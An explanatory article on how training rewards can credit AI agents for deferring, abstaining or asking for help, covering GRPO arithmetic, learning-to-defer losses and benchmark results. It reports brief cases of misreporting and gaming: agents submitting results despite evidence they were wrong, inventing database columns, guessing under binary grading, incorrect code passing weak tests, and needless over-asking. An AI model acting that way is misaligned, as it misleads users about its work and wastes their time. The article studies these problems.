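# Rewarding an AI agent for handing a task to a better-suited party

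## What handing a task off means, and how a reward can credit it

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code, searching the web, filling in forms or sending messages. Another party could do many of these tasks as well or better. In a hand-off, the agent passes a task, or a step of it, to such a party instead of doing it alone. This party is called the receiver, and it may be a person, a software tool or another model. Agents learn much of their behaviour in training, where a numerical score called the reward strengthens some habits and weakens others. The usual reward is based only on the agent's own attempt, so a well-judged hand-off earns nothing. Several research groups have designed rewards that credit such hand-offs.

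*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation broadly, as a sequence of decisions that assigns tasks and also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. Work on rewards mostly addresses the narrower question of whether an agent should hand off a given task, and what reward it should receive if it does.

### The agent's options

The agent usually attempts the task itself. For example, when a user asks a coding agent to rename a variable throughout a file, the agent renames it.

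The agent can also abstain, which means it gives no answer and names no receiver. This prevents a wrong action but leaves the task undone. For example, a household robot told to "bring me the mug from the table" should stop if it sees no mug there. Current models seldom abstain. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models that could serve as a robot's planner on 6,069 pairs of images and instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of the pairs, and Qwen 3.5 27B least often, on 9.2%. The models abstained mostly because the object was plainly missing, and less often because the instruction could have meant more than one object.

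In help-seeking, the agent asks for information or advice and then finishes the task itself. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical assistant program that might ask for laboratory results before it recommends a treatment. Coding agents also seek help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and sorted the reasons it stopped on its own. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to ask for missing passwords or access in 12%. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests some sense of its own limits, although Anthropic cautions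 that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

Deferral goes further, because the receiver's answer replaces the agent's. In a common case, a moderation program sends a doubtful comment to a human moderator, whose ruling then stands. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studies similar choices in experiments where a model predicts whether a lender will approve a loan, or whether a guest will cancel a hotel booking, and then either acts on its prediction or leaves the decision to a human. An agent asked about a large table can defer to a tool by running a database query and reporting the result. A small model can also defer to a bigger one. *xRouter* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained system in which a model with 7 billion parameters either answers the user directly or calls on a pool of twelve other models at various prices.

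These options overlap more than their names suggest. In *MASH*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) trained a model to seek help by searching an encyclopedia only when it could not answer a question from memory. They then removed the search tool and counted every attempted search as an abstention. The same learned behavior worked for both because each requires the model to distinguish questions it can answer alone from those it cannot.

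### What a reward does in training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, some procedure gives each output a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs with high rewards more probable. Saying that an agent "earns" 0.7 for an action is shorthand for the direction and strength of this adjustment. The designer's main decision is therefore what the reward measures.

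One answer is human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of what people prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good replies, which the model learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and a separate reward model learned from these rankings to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the outputs of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

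When a program can check the answer, the reward doesn't need a model of human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A checking function gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero for anything else. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists suitable areas, including mathematics, code that must pass tests, formal proofs, factual questions with an answer in a database, and games. The agent has no learned preference model to exploit, though incorrect code can still pass weak tests. Checkable tasks are also convenient for studying hand-offs, because the checker can score the final answer regardless of who produced it. Both Gul and colleagues and Qian and colleagues use them.

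A common method for turning rewards into adjustments to the model is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model answers the same question several times (64 in the original work, 16 in that of Gul and colleagues). An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers above the average more probable and those below it less probable. If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, the right answer has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong answer has one of about −0.6. Earlier methods needed a second large model to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's average instead.

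Under this comparison, an action becomes more likely only if it earns more reward than the alternatives the model tried on the same task, so an agent that never tries a hand-off cannot learn that one would have earned more. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

### The arithmetic of a single task

For example, an agent might have a probability p = 0.4 of succeeding on a task alone, while a receiver has a probability q = 0.9. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Using the receiver subtracts c = 0.2 from the reward, whether or not the receiver gets the task right.

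If only the agent's own correct answers count, attempting the task earns 0.4 on average and handing it off earns 0. The agent would still do better to attempt the task even if the receiver never failed and handing off carried no penalty. If the reward instead depends on the joint result, meaning whether the task came out right no matter who did it, handing off earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which is more than the 0.4 from attempting it. On an easier task, where the agent's own chance of success is 0.8, attempting earns more than handing off.

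| What the reward counts | Attempt, p = 0.4 | Attempt, p = 0.8 | Hand off, q = 0.9, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's own correct answers | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The joint result, less the price of help | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

GRPO compares each output's reward with the average for its group. A group of twenty outputs for the harder task might contain ten attempts and ten hand-offs, with results that match the probabilities exactly. Four attempts succeed and earn 1 each, while six fail and earn 0. Nine hand-offs earn 0.8 and one earns −0.2. The group average is 0.55. Hand-offs average 0.7 and attempts 0.4, so on balance training shifts the agent towards handing off. Yet the four successful attempts earn the highest individual rewards, because they avoid the 0.2 deduction for getting help. Training discourages attempting only because of the six failures, and a small group could easily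 leave out most of them by chance. Under the reward that counts only the agent's own answers, the same group averages 0.2 and all ten hand-offs fall below that average.

The general rule is to hand off when p, the agent's chance of succeeding on its own, is below q − c, because the agent then earns more by handing off. The hand-off threshold, q − c, is 0.7 in the example. The theory of learning to defer formally justifies this rule. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same comparison as its standard, with c split into a fixed fee and a charge for waiting.

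Because c is a fraction of what a correct answer is worth, it depends on both the stakes and the receiver's bill. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) considers a junior model that can pass its work to a senior one, and defines the price of help as the cost of the hand-off divided by the cost of a wrong answer. If a call to the senior model costs one dollar and an error costs five, c is 0.2. If an error costs a hundred, c is 0.01, and the junior model should hand off nearly everything that the senior does better. Shaikh also considers an agent that can hand off midway. Finishing alone has a cost too, so the simplest version of the rule adds the cost of the agent's remaining work to the threshold, which makes a hand-off more attractive early in a long task than near its end.

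DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat the human's decision as correct by definition. In this special case, q is 1 and the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of labour cost to error cost. If an error costs four times as much as the human's labour, the agent should act only if it is at least 75% sure. In the moderation experiments of *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), human review cost about 0.64 times as much as an undetected error, which puts the threshold at about 36% by the same formula. Even fairly poor automatic decisions can therefore be worth keeping when human review is expensive relative to an error.

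Some designs subtract the cost of help only when the task succeeds. Qian and colleagues give failure a reward of zero, whatever the agent spent, and give cheaper successes a higher reward. With the numbers above, a hand-off is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the threshold moves up slightly, but the reasoning stays the same. Gul and colleagues, who also discount only correct answers, prove that the best possible policy answers from memory when its accuracy without searching exceeds the highest reward it could expect from searching.

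### Handing off too much and too little

The rule defines two errors. Over-deferral is handing off a task when p is at or above q − c, so that attempting it would have been at least as good on average. Under-deferral is attempting a task when p is below q − c, so that handing it off would have been better on average, even after subtracting c for the help. In the running example, a hand-off at p = 0.8 loses 0.1 on average, and an attempt at p = 0.4 loses 0.3. Both definitions depend on the chances beforehand, so an agent that attempts the harder task and happens to succeed has still under-deferred.

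Kiyani and colleagues work with a related error, "missed support", in which the agent acts alone on a task where help would have materially improved its output. An agent could avoid this error by always asking for help, so they look for the policy that asks least often while keeping missed support under a chosen limit.

The agent does not know p and has to act on an estimate. If the estimate is biased, the agent will hand off too rarely or too often. For example, an agent that has a 0.4 chance of success but estimates 0.75 will attempt a task it should hand off. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias of this kind has the same effect as a misplaced threshold. They also found that models use different thresholds even when the prompt states how accurate the prediction is likely to be. Qwen3.5-9B handed half of its decisions to a human when the stated accuracy was about 56%, while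 GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. For a business where an error costs four times as much as a person's attention, Qwen3.5-9B defers too little and GPT-5-nano defers too much.

Over-deferral is usually hard to prove, because it depends on what the agent could have done alone. You et al. avoided this problem by raising the penalty for asking for help to 1.5 points. A correct answer from the expert then scored at most −0.5, less than a wrong answer from the model itself, so no value of p could justify asking. All seven models in their main experiment still asked, at rates from 20.8% to 94.1%. Switching off the models' step-by-step reasoning probably made this worse, but in a wider test of 46 models, 28 still asked on clearly more than 5% of questions at the same penalty. These models had only read the scoring rules in a prompt and had not been trained with a reward to follow them, and stating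 a penalty is evidently not enough to make a model take it into account.

Researchers who want better-judged hand-offs take three approaches. The first, used by Gul and colleagues and Qian and colleagues, is to score the joint result and penalize requests for help, so that the agent learns the threshold from its rewards. The second is to reward the hand-off itself. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys similar "orchestration rewards", some of which reward an agent for splitting work well among others. The third keeps the choice out of the agent's reward. It trains the agent to give an honest estimate of p, and a fixed rule outside the model compares that estimate with q − c.

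## Why ordinary training rewards attempting the task

All three approaches start from the view that training strengthens an agent's habit of attempting tasks because the usual rewards give no credit for well-judged hand-offs. Researchers attribute the habit to automatic graders that mark answers right or wrong, and to human raters who judge a reply before they can see its consequences.

### Grading answers right or wrong

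Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. An agent with probability p of being right earns p on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) states this as a general result for binary graders, which give only zeros and ones and give zero to every abstention. Abstaining is never the best response under these graders, whatever the model believes about the correct answer, because at least one candidate answer has some chance of earning the point.

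Under binary grading, a model that guesses can outrank one that admits ignorance. If two models can each correctly answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test, and one says "I don't know" to the other 40 while the other guesses and is right a tenth of the time, the guesser scores 64 and the other model 60. The guesser also gives 36 false answers. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use binary grading, including SWE-bench, which checks whether a coding agent's changes pass a set of software tests. The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate answers on a scale, but its instructions may still place an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains errors. Developers who tune their models to do well on such benchmarks are therefore likely to produce models that guess.

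The same arithmetic applies in training when a checking program assigns the reward. Under GRPO, an abstention that receives a reward of 0 can never score above its group's average, so training never reinforces it.

Whether a hand-off earns credit depends largely on when the response is graded. A search tool returns results before the agent submits its answer, so the grader scores the joint result and the hand-off can earn the point. If the agent ends its turn with a question to the user, the grader finds no answer and gives 0. Kalai and colleagues list requests for clarification among the responses that earn nothing. They add that search tools do not remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still scores better than admitting uncertainty when the search is inconclusive. They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the instructions.

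This argument shows which behavior scores best, but models do not always adopt that behavior. The models that You and colleagues tested kept asking an expert for help when asking was certain to lower their score.

### Raters who see a single turn

Reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't score responses against a fixed answer key, so a clarifying question could in principle earn a high reward. However, raters usually judge only the assistant's next message. A direct answer looks finished, while a question helps only after the user has replied and the assistant has used the reply. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that raters therefore favor complete answers that presume too much. In one of its examples, GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one meaning of "football" when asked a question about it.

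Zhang and colleagues present this explanation as speculation. Their remedy is to judge each candidate response by how the conversation ends. They took real search queries for which annotators had recorded several different correct answers, and treated each answer as the one a different user wanted. When the model proposed a clarifying question, a second model replied as each user, and the assistant then gave that user a final answer. The question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. Direct answers were scored the same way and won ties, which discourages needless questions. If three users want three different answers, a direct answer scores at most 1/3, while a question that leads to the right answer for two of them scores 2/3. The researchers then trained the assistant on pairs of better and worse responses.

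They tested three small models on 1,960 questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. They measured performance with an F1 score, which is high only if the system gives the answers its users expected and leaves few out.

| How the system was trained | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| To answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| To ask, by imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| To ask, with a reward model built on single-turn ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
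| To ask, with scores from the end of the conversation | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The third row comes closest to testing the explanation. The reward model had learned from 3.8 million single-turn comparisons, yet training against it raised Llama 2's score by only 2.4 points and Gemma's by less than one, and slightly lowered Llama 3's. Single-turn ratings are evidently a poor guide to which questions are useful. But the experiment doesn't show how strongly raters prefer answers over questions, because the reward model compared questions only with other questions.

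The systems in the last three rows always ask. When Zhang and colleagues let the Llama 2 system choose, it asked on 56% of the questions and scored 24.3, barely above the 23.4 it would have scored by asking equally often at random. It was better at recognizing when its direct answer would be right, with 61.9% accuracy against 55.4% for random choice. The training taught the model how to ask useful questions much better than when to ask them.

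Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the idea to longer conversations. Their reward for a message is the average value of the whole conversation that follows it, which they estimate by letting a language model play the user for a few more turns. The value of a conversation has three parts:

value = task score + rating for engagement − charge for length

The task score measures whether the final product is correct, for example whether the code passes its tests. A language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. The penalty rises with the amount of text in the conversation, up to a maximum of 1, to roughly account for the user's time.

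One of their cases compares several rewards on the same two replies. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code that assumes the user wants everything in lower case and common words removed. The other asks about the user's preferences. A language model that rated immediate helpfulness scored the code higher. A reward for immediate correctness gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. A reward based on the next two or three turns was clearly higher for the question, because the user's answer led to correct code.

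Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with this reward. They compared the trained version that performed best overall with the original model and with the original model prompted to ask questions. The original model solved 9.3% of coding problems, the prompted model 11.0% and the trained model 13.0%. On difficult mathematics problems, the figures were 11.0%, 12.5% and 16.5%. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and took 10.4% less of the participants' time than the original. The prompted model took the most time, partly because it asked unnecessary questions, and one participant complained of getting the same ones "over and over".

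After training, the model also asked for clarification when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions about short passages, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15% for GPT-4o and 16% for the original Llama model. But it also did so on about 28% of the clear ones, compared with about 4% for GPT-4o. A forward-looking reward can therefore make an agent less reluctant to ask questions but still leave it poor at judging when one is needed.

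### Tasks with missing information

Most benchmarks for agents give complete instructions and so cannot measure this judgment. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI built one that withholds information on purpose. They took 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks from existing benchmarks and planted 1,131 gaps in them, three to five per task. In 42% of the gaps, a necessary detail is missing. For example, one database task is to count "quick pit stops" in motor races, but the instructions don't define how short a quick stop is. Another 36% are requests with several reasonable readings, such as a filter for "countries in the Middle East". The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names schools in southern California.

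The agent can ask questions through a tool named ask_human. A language model checks whether each question targets one of the planted gaps. If it does, the tool returns the missing detail, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Most gaps become visible only once the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps when it could read a database task and ask questions but could not inspect the database, and more than 60% when it had full access.

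Elfeki and colleagues kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without help and at least one model usually solved it when given all the missing details. Failure on these tasks therefore mainly reflects how poorly models ask for information, since they could do most of the work when they had it.

The benchmark's measure of asking, Ask-F1, combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a planted gap. Recall is the share of the gaps that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

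Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an agent faces five gaps and asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap, its recall is 4/5, or 80%, but its precision is only 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or about 14.5%. An agent that asks one well-aimed question and guesses the rest has 100% precision and 20% recall, for a score of 33.3%. An agent that resolves four gaps with five questions scores 80%. Because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower value, an agent can't earn a high score by flooding the user with questions or by asking a single safe one.

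The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with every missing detail supplied and then with the ask_human tool.

| Model | Database, all details | Database, must ask | Coding, all details | Coding, must ask | Ask-F1, database | Ask-F1, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 32.1% | 35.6% |
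| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 44.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 57.5% | 29.9% |

These figures come from the copy of the paper on Scale AI's website. Another version by Elfeki and colleagues has success rates within five points of these, but much lower precision for the GPT models' database questions.

Success falls partly because the benchmark requires an agent to resolve every gap to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. An agent that resolved each of four gaps independently at that rate would resolve all four in about 14% of its attempts. The tool is also stricter than a colleague would be. It rejects broad questions, and a question that covers two gaps resolves at most one.

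The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models seldom asked questions, averaging between one and two per task, and worked confidently from false assumptions. In one case, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to represent "stable economic conditions", even though the documentation stated that the column did not exist in the database. Access to the tool barely changed how these models failed, since they rarely detected that anything was missing.

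Gemini 3.1 Pro asked many more questions on database tasks, averaging 6.6. It resolved 59% of the gaps, but only 36% of its questions addressed one. On coding tasks, it asked fewer than three questions and resolved 36% of the gaps.

Claude Opus 4.6 often recognized that it lacked something but did not act on it. Elfeki and colleagues examined 20 failed database attempts in which it had pursued the wrong goal or made up information while the tool was available. In eight, it submitted a result despite clear evidence that the result was wrong. The sample is small, but it suggests that noticing a gap and asking about it are separate skills. On coding tasks, Claude asked more questions than any other model, but only about a quarter were relevant.

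Newer models do considerably better. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.67, followed by MuseSpark 1.3 with 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.32. The leaderboard doesn't specify whether these scores are success rates or Ask-F1, but all three are higher than any of the four earlier models achieved on either measure when it had to ask.

Elfeki and colleagues blame training and benchmarks that reward only a correct result, so that a lucky guess counts as much as an answer the agent confirmed. Their comparison of finished models can't show that this is the cause. Their better evidence is that a smaller model asked better questions and solved more tasks after they trained it with a reward for well-aimed questions.

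### The habits of untrained routers

A router is a model that decides whether to answer each request or pass it to another model. When Qian and colleagues tested models as routers without special training, most answered directly, even when instructed to pass on requests they were unsure about. This tendency was strongest in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. When routers did consult another model, they almost always wrote their own answer afterwards instead of submitting the other model's answer unchanged, so these consultations were mostly help-seeking rather than deferral.

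Answering directly is often the right choice for a strong model. GPT-5 scored 97% as a router on the mathematics problems in MATH-500 and had little to gain from help. GPT-4o is a clearer example of a model that deferred too little. It scored 22% as a router on the 2024 problems from AIME, a demanding mathematics competition, although it could have called GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini scored 93% in the same role, at less than half the average cost per problem.

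The habit can also persist after training meant to remove it. Qian and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B kept reasoning at length on its own despite being trained to call other models, while the older Qwen2.5-7B learned to delegate. They suspect that earlier training had fixed Qwen3-4B in a particular style of reasoning.

Other routers hand tasks off readily but choose the recipients badly. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B as routers on 300 very hard questions from many academic fields. Each could call four models and was told to get the best results at the lowest cost. Qwen3-8B called GPT-5, the strongest model available, in 73% of cases. GPT-5 called either itself or the smaller GPT-5-mini in 98% of cases, and called GPT-5-mini most often.

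In Su and colleagues' main experiments, Qwen3-8B answered 4.7% of the hard academic questions correctly with only basic tools such as web search. With other models to call, it answered 30.6% correctly, but its average cost per question, across this test and an easier one, rose from 1.3 to 27.6 cents. Handing off made sense for a model that could do so little alone, but it used the most expensive receiver too often, since a trained version of the same model scored higher at a third of the cost.

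GPT-5 did worse when it could delegate to other models than when it had basic tools. Its score fell from 35.1% to 21.2% on the hard questions and from 74.0% to 57.5% on the easier test. Su and colleagues attribute the fall to its tendency to choose GPT-5-mini. Delegating saved about 12 cents per question on average, but GPT-5 got about 15 fewer answers right per hundred questions. It therefore delegated too much for anyone who values a correct answer at more than roughly 80 cents.

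## Scoring the joint result: learning to defer

Well before language-model agents existed, researchers worked out how to score the joint result for classifiers. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" or "healthy" for a chest X-ray. A classifier that defers leaves the X-ray to a radiologist. The papers usually call the receiver an "expert", even when it is another model.

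### From rejecting cases to deferring them

Research on learning to defer began with classifiers that could reject a doubtful input instead of labeling it. C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 analyzed such classifiers, with a fixed penalty of c for a rejection and 1 for an error. The classifier should answer only when its most likely label has at least a 1 − c probability of being right. This is also the threshold for handing off to a receiver that is never wrong.

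A fixed penalty for rejecting a case is the same however well the case is then decided. As *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) points out, a classifier trained this way learns when to reject without access to the expert who decides afterwards. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the expert's loss on each case and named the approach learning to defer. They proved that learning to reject is a special case of learning to defer in which the expert does equally well on every input, for example because the expert is never wrong.

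Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for melanoma and can hand a patient to a doctor, who can run more tests. The model is often wrong about melanomas that lack pigment, so if it were trained to defer whenever it was unsure, it would hand over every suspected one. But if the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. It should also hand over cases the doctor is unusually good at, even when it is fairly confident itself. Madras and colleagues apply the same reasoning to fairness. If a judge makes poor or biased decisions about some group, a less biased model may do better to keep those cases even when it is uncertain.

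### The deferral loss and its best rule

The deferral loss on a single case is:

loss = [the agent's label is wrong], if the agent answers

loss = [the receiver's label is wrong] + c, if the agent defers

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if false, and c is the penalty for using help. Minimizing this loss is the same as maximizing the joint result minus this penalty.

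As before, p and q are the chances that the agent and the receiver are right, but here they are conditional on everything the agent can see about the case. The expected loss is 1 − p for answering and 1 − q + c for deferring, so deferring has the lower expected loss when p < q − c. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove this rule for c = 0, and Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, give the version with the fee c.

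This is the familiar hand-off threshold, except that q now varies from case to case along with p. An agent that is 55% sure should answer if the receiver would be right half the time. An agent that is 90% sure should defer if the receiver would be right 99% of the time and the penalty for asking for help is 0.05, because 0.99 − 0.05 is 0.94, which is more than 0.90. Low confidence is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a good deferral. q can also be high just because the receiver knows something the agent does not, such as a patient's history.

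### A loss that training can use

Neural networks learn by small adjustments that reduce a smoothly changing loss, but the deferral loss changes in jumps. A slight adjustment usually doesn't change the agent's choice, so the loss stays the same and doesn't show which way to adjust.

The problem is hard even for linear models. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied pairs of linear functions, one that picks the label and one that decides whether to defer. They proved that even when some such pair makes no errors, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin flip. The proof assumes that NP ≠ RP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast randomized algorithm. They also wrote the problem as an integer program, which a commercial solver can solve exactly for datasets of moderate size.

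Researchers therefore train on a surrogate, a smooth loss whose minimum should lead to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one extra label. The network gives every option a score, and a standard function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The loss on one case is:

loss = −log(share of the true label) − [the receiver is right] × log(share of "defer")

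The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The second applies only if the receiver labeled this case correctly.

Training raises the score of "defer" on cases the receiver gets right and lowers it on the others. For example, suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia, and the network gives 0.5 to "pneumonia", 0.2 to "healthy" and 0.3 to "defer". If the radiologist correctly diagnosed pneumonia, the loss is 0.69 + 1.20 = 1.89. The next training step raises the score of "defer" in proportion to 0.4, lowers that of "healthy" by the same amount and leaves "pneumonia" unchanged. If the radiologist missed the pneumonia, the loss is 0.69, and the step raises "pneumonia" in proportion to 0.5 and lowers "healthy" and "defer" in proportion to 0.2 and 0.3.

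Over many similar cases, these adjustments balance out. If label i has probability pᵢ of being correct, its share settles at pᵢ / (1 + q), and the share of "defer" settles at q / (1 + q). The table shows the result for X-rays with a 60% chance of showing pneumonia.

| Radiologist's accuracy on such X-rays | "Pneumonia" | "Healthy" | "Defer" | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 44.4% | Defer |
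| 50% | 40.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% | Pneumonia |

The classifier's confidence is the same in both rows, but it should defer only in the first. Because all the shares have the same denominator, picking the highest share amounts to comparing p with q, which is the best rule when deferring carries no penalty.

To include a fee, *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) multiplies the "defer" term by 1 minus the penalty for deferring. The penalty must stay between 0 and 1, so a wrong hand-off cannot carry a larger penalty than a wrong answer. If the penalty is 0.3 for a successful hand-off and 1 for a failed one, the average weight on "defer" in the first row falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. This is below 0.6, so the classifier should now answer. In practice, such a fee applies only to successful hand-offs, as in the reward that Qian and colleagues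 used for routers. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) gets a similar effect by adding 0.05 to the receiver's error and dividing by 1.05. The penalty is then 1 for a failed hand-off and about 0.05 for a successful one.

### What consistency guarantees

A surrogate is useful only if minimizing it also minimizes the deferral loss. The basic guarantee, called Bayes-consistency, is that this happens with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function. Mozannar and Sontag's loss was the first for learning to defer that has this guarantee with more than two labels. The loss that Madras and colleagues used earlier does not have it.

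Real models have limited flexibility, and realizable consistency is a guarantee for a limited family of models, such as linear ones. A surrogate has this guarantee if, whenever some model in the family would make no errors together with the receiver, minimizing the surrogate within that family finds such a model. Mozannar and colleagues showed that the 2020 loss lacks this guarantee, as does a 2022 alternative that scores each option separately. In a simple test where an error-free linear pair existed, all the earlier methods they tried failed to find a good one.

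The formula for the 2020 loss shows why. When the receiver is right, the loss is lowest if the network splits its shares evenly between the true label and "defer", which gives 1.39. A network that sensibly gives 99% to "defer" and 0.5% to the true label has a loss of about 5.3. Training therefore makes the network learn the labels even of cases that it will hand off, and a small network may have no capacity to spare for them. The loss that Mozannar and colleagues propose instead adds the two shares before taking the logarithm:

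loss = −2 log(share of the true label + [the receiver is right] × share of "defer")

The same network now has a loss of about 0.01. They proved that this loss function is realizable-consistent for many families of models, including linear ones, but could not determine whether it is also Bayes-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved that it is in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*. They also described a wider family of loss functions, some of which keep both guarantees when there is a fee for deferring.

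Limited capacity is also the main reason to train the classifier and the deferral decision together. They can instead be trained separately, with a second model that predicts whether the receiver will be right and a rule to defer when that model's confidence exceeds the classifier's. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with two groups in which the receiver classifies the larger group perfectly and a straight line can separate the labels only in the smaller one. A linear classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and probably separates neither well. With joint training, the larger group can be deferred to the receiver and the classifier fitted to the smaller one. With a flexible enough model and enough data, separate training reaches the same rule, so joint training helps most when models are small and data is scarce.

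### Several receivers

With several receivers, the best rule compares p with the highest value of q − c among them. The natural surrogate has one "defer" option per receiver. Adding a receiver cannot make the best possible system worse, because the agent can ignore it.

Liu and colleagues found that additional receivers can still make a trained system worse. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in many categories, and gradually added simulated dog experts. Each expert was right 85% of the time on its own five breeds and 75% of the time on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. As they added experts, the classifier's accuracy fell, and eventually the whole system's accuracy fell too.

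This happens because the denominator in the formula for the shares becomes 1 plus the sum of all the receivers' accuracies. Suppose the true label has a probability of 0.7 and its rival 0.3, and each receiver is right 60% of the time. With one receiver, the two labels settle at shares of 44% and 19%. With eight identical receivers, they settle at 12% and 5%. The best decision is the same, but the gap between the labels shrinks from 25 points to 7, so a network that learns from limited data confuses them more easily. Earlier work had found that a single receiver weakened the classifier in a similar way, but only when the loss included a fee. Liu and colleagues propose rewarding only one receiver per case, the one that the network already scores highest among those that were right.

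Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, object that this remedy penalizes every other receiver that was right, so a receiver with a small early lead keeps gaining and the system may never use a rare specialist. In a simulation built to test this, the remedy never chose the specialist on cases that several receivers got right, while their own method chose it 99.4% of the time. Their method drops the shared pool of options. One part of the network estimates the probability of each label, and a separate output for each receiver estimates how likely that receiver is to be right. The system then picks the label or receiver with the highest estimate.

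They tested their method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with simulated receivers whose skills overlapped. Its accuracy stayed at about 92% as the number of receivers rose from 8 to 32, while a rival method's accuracy fell from 86% to 78%. A classifier working alone scored 91%. The results were less clear when the task was to predict forest types and the receivers were five other models. The whole system scored 93.4%, but its own classifier scored 94.1%. If both figures cover all the test cases, the hand-offs lost more correct answers than they gained.

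This design loses some of the intended benefit of joint training, because the receivers' answers no longer affect the classifier's part of the loss and the classifier therefore cannot concentrate on cases that the receivers handle badly. The method is close to the separate comparison of confidences that Mozannar and Sontag criticized. Its good results suggest that, for flexible networks with many receivers, accurate estimates of p and q matter more than a specialized classifier.

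### Adding deferral to a finished model

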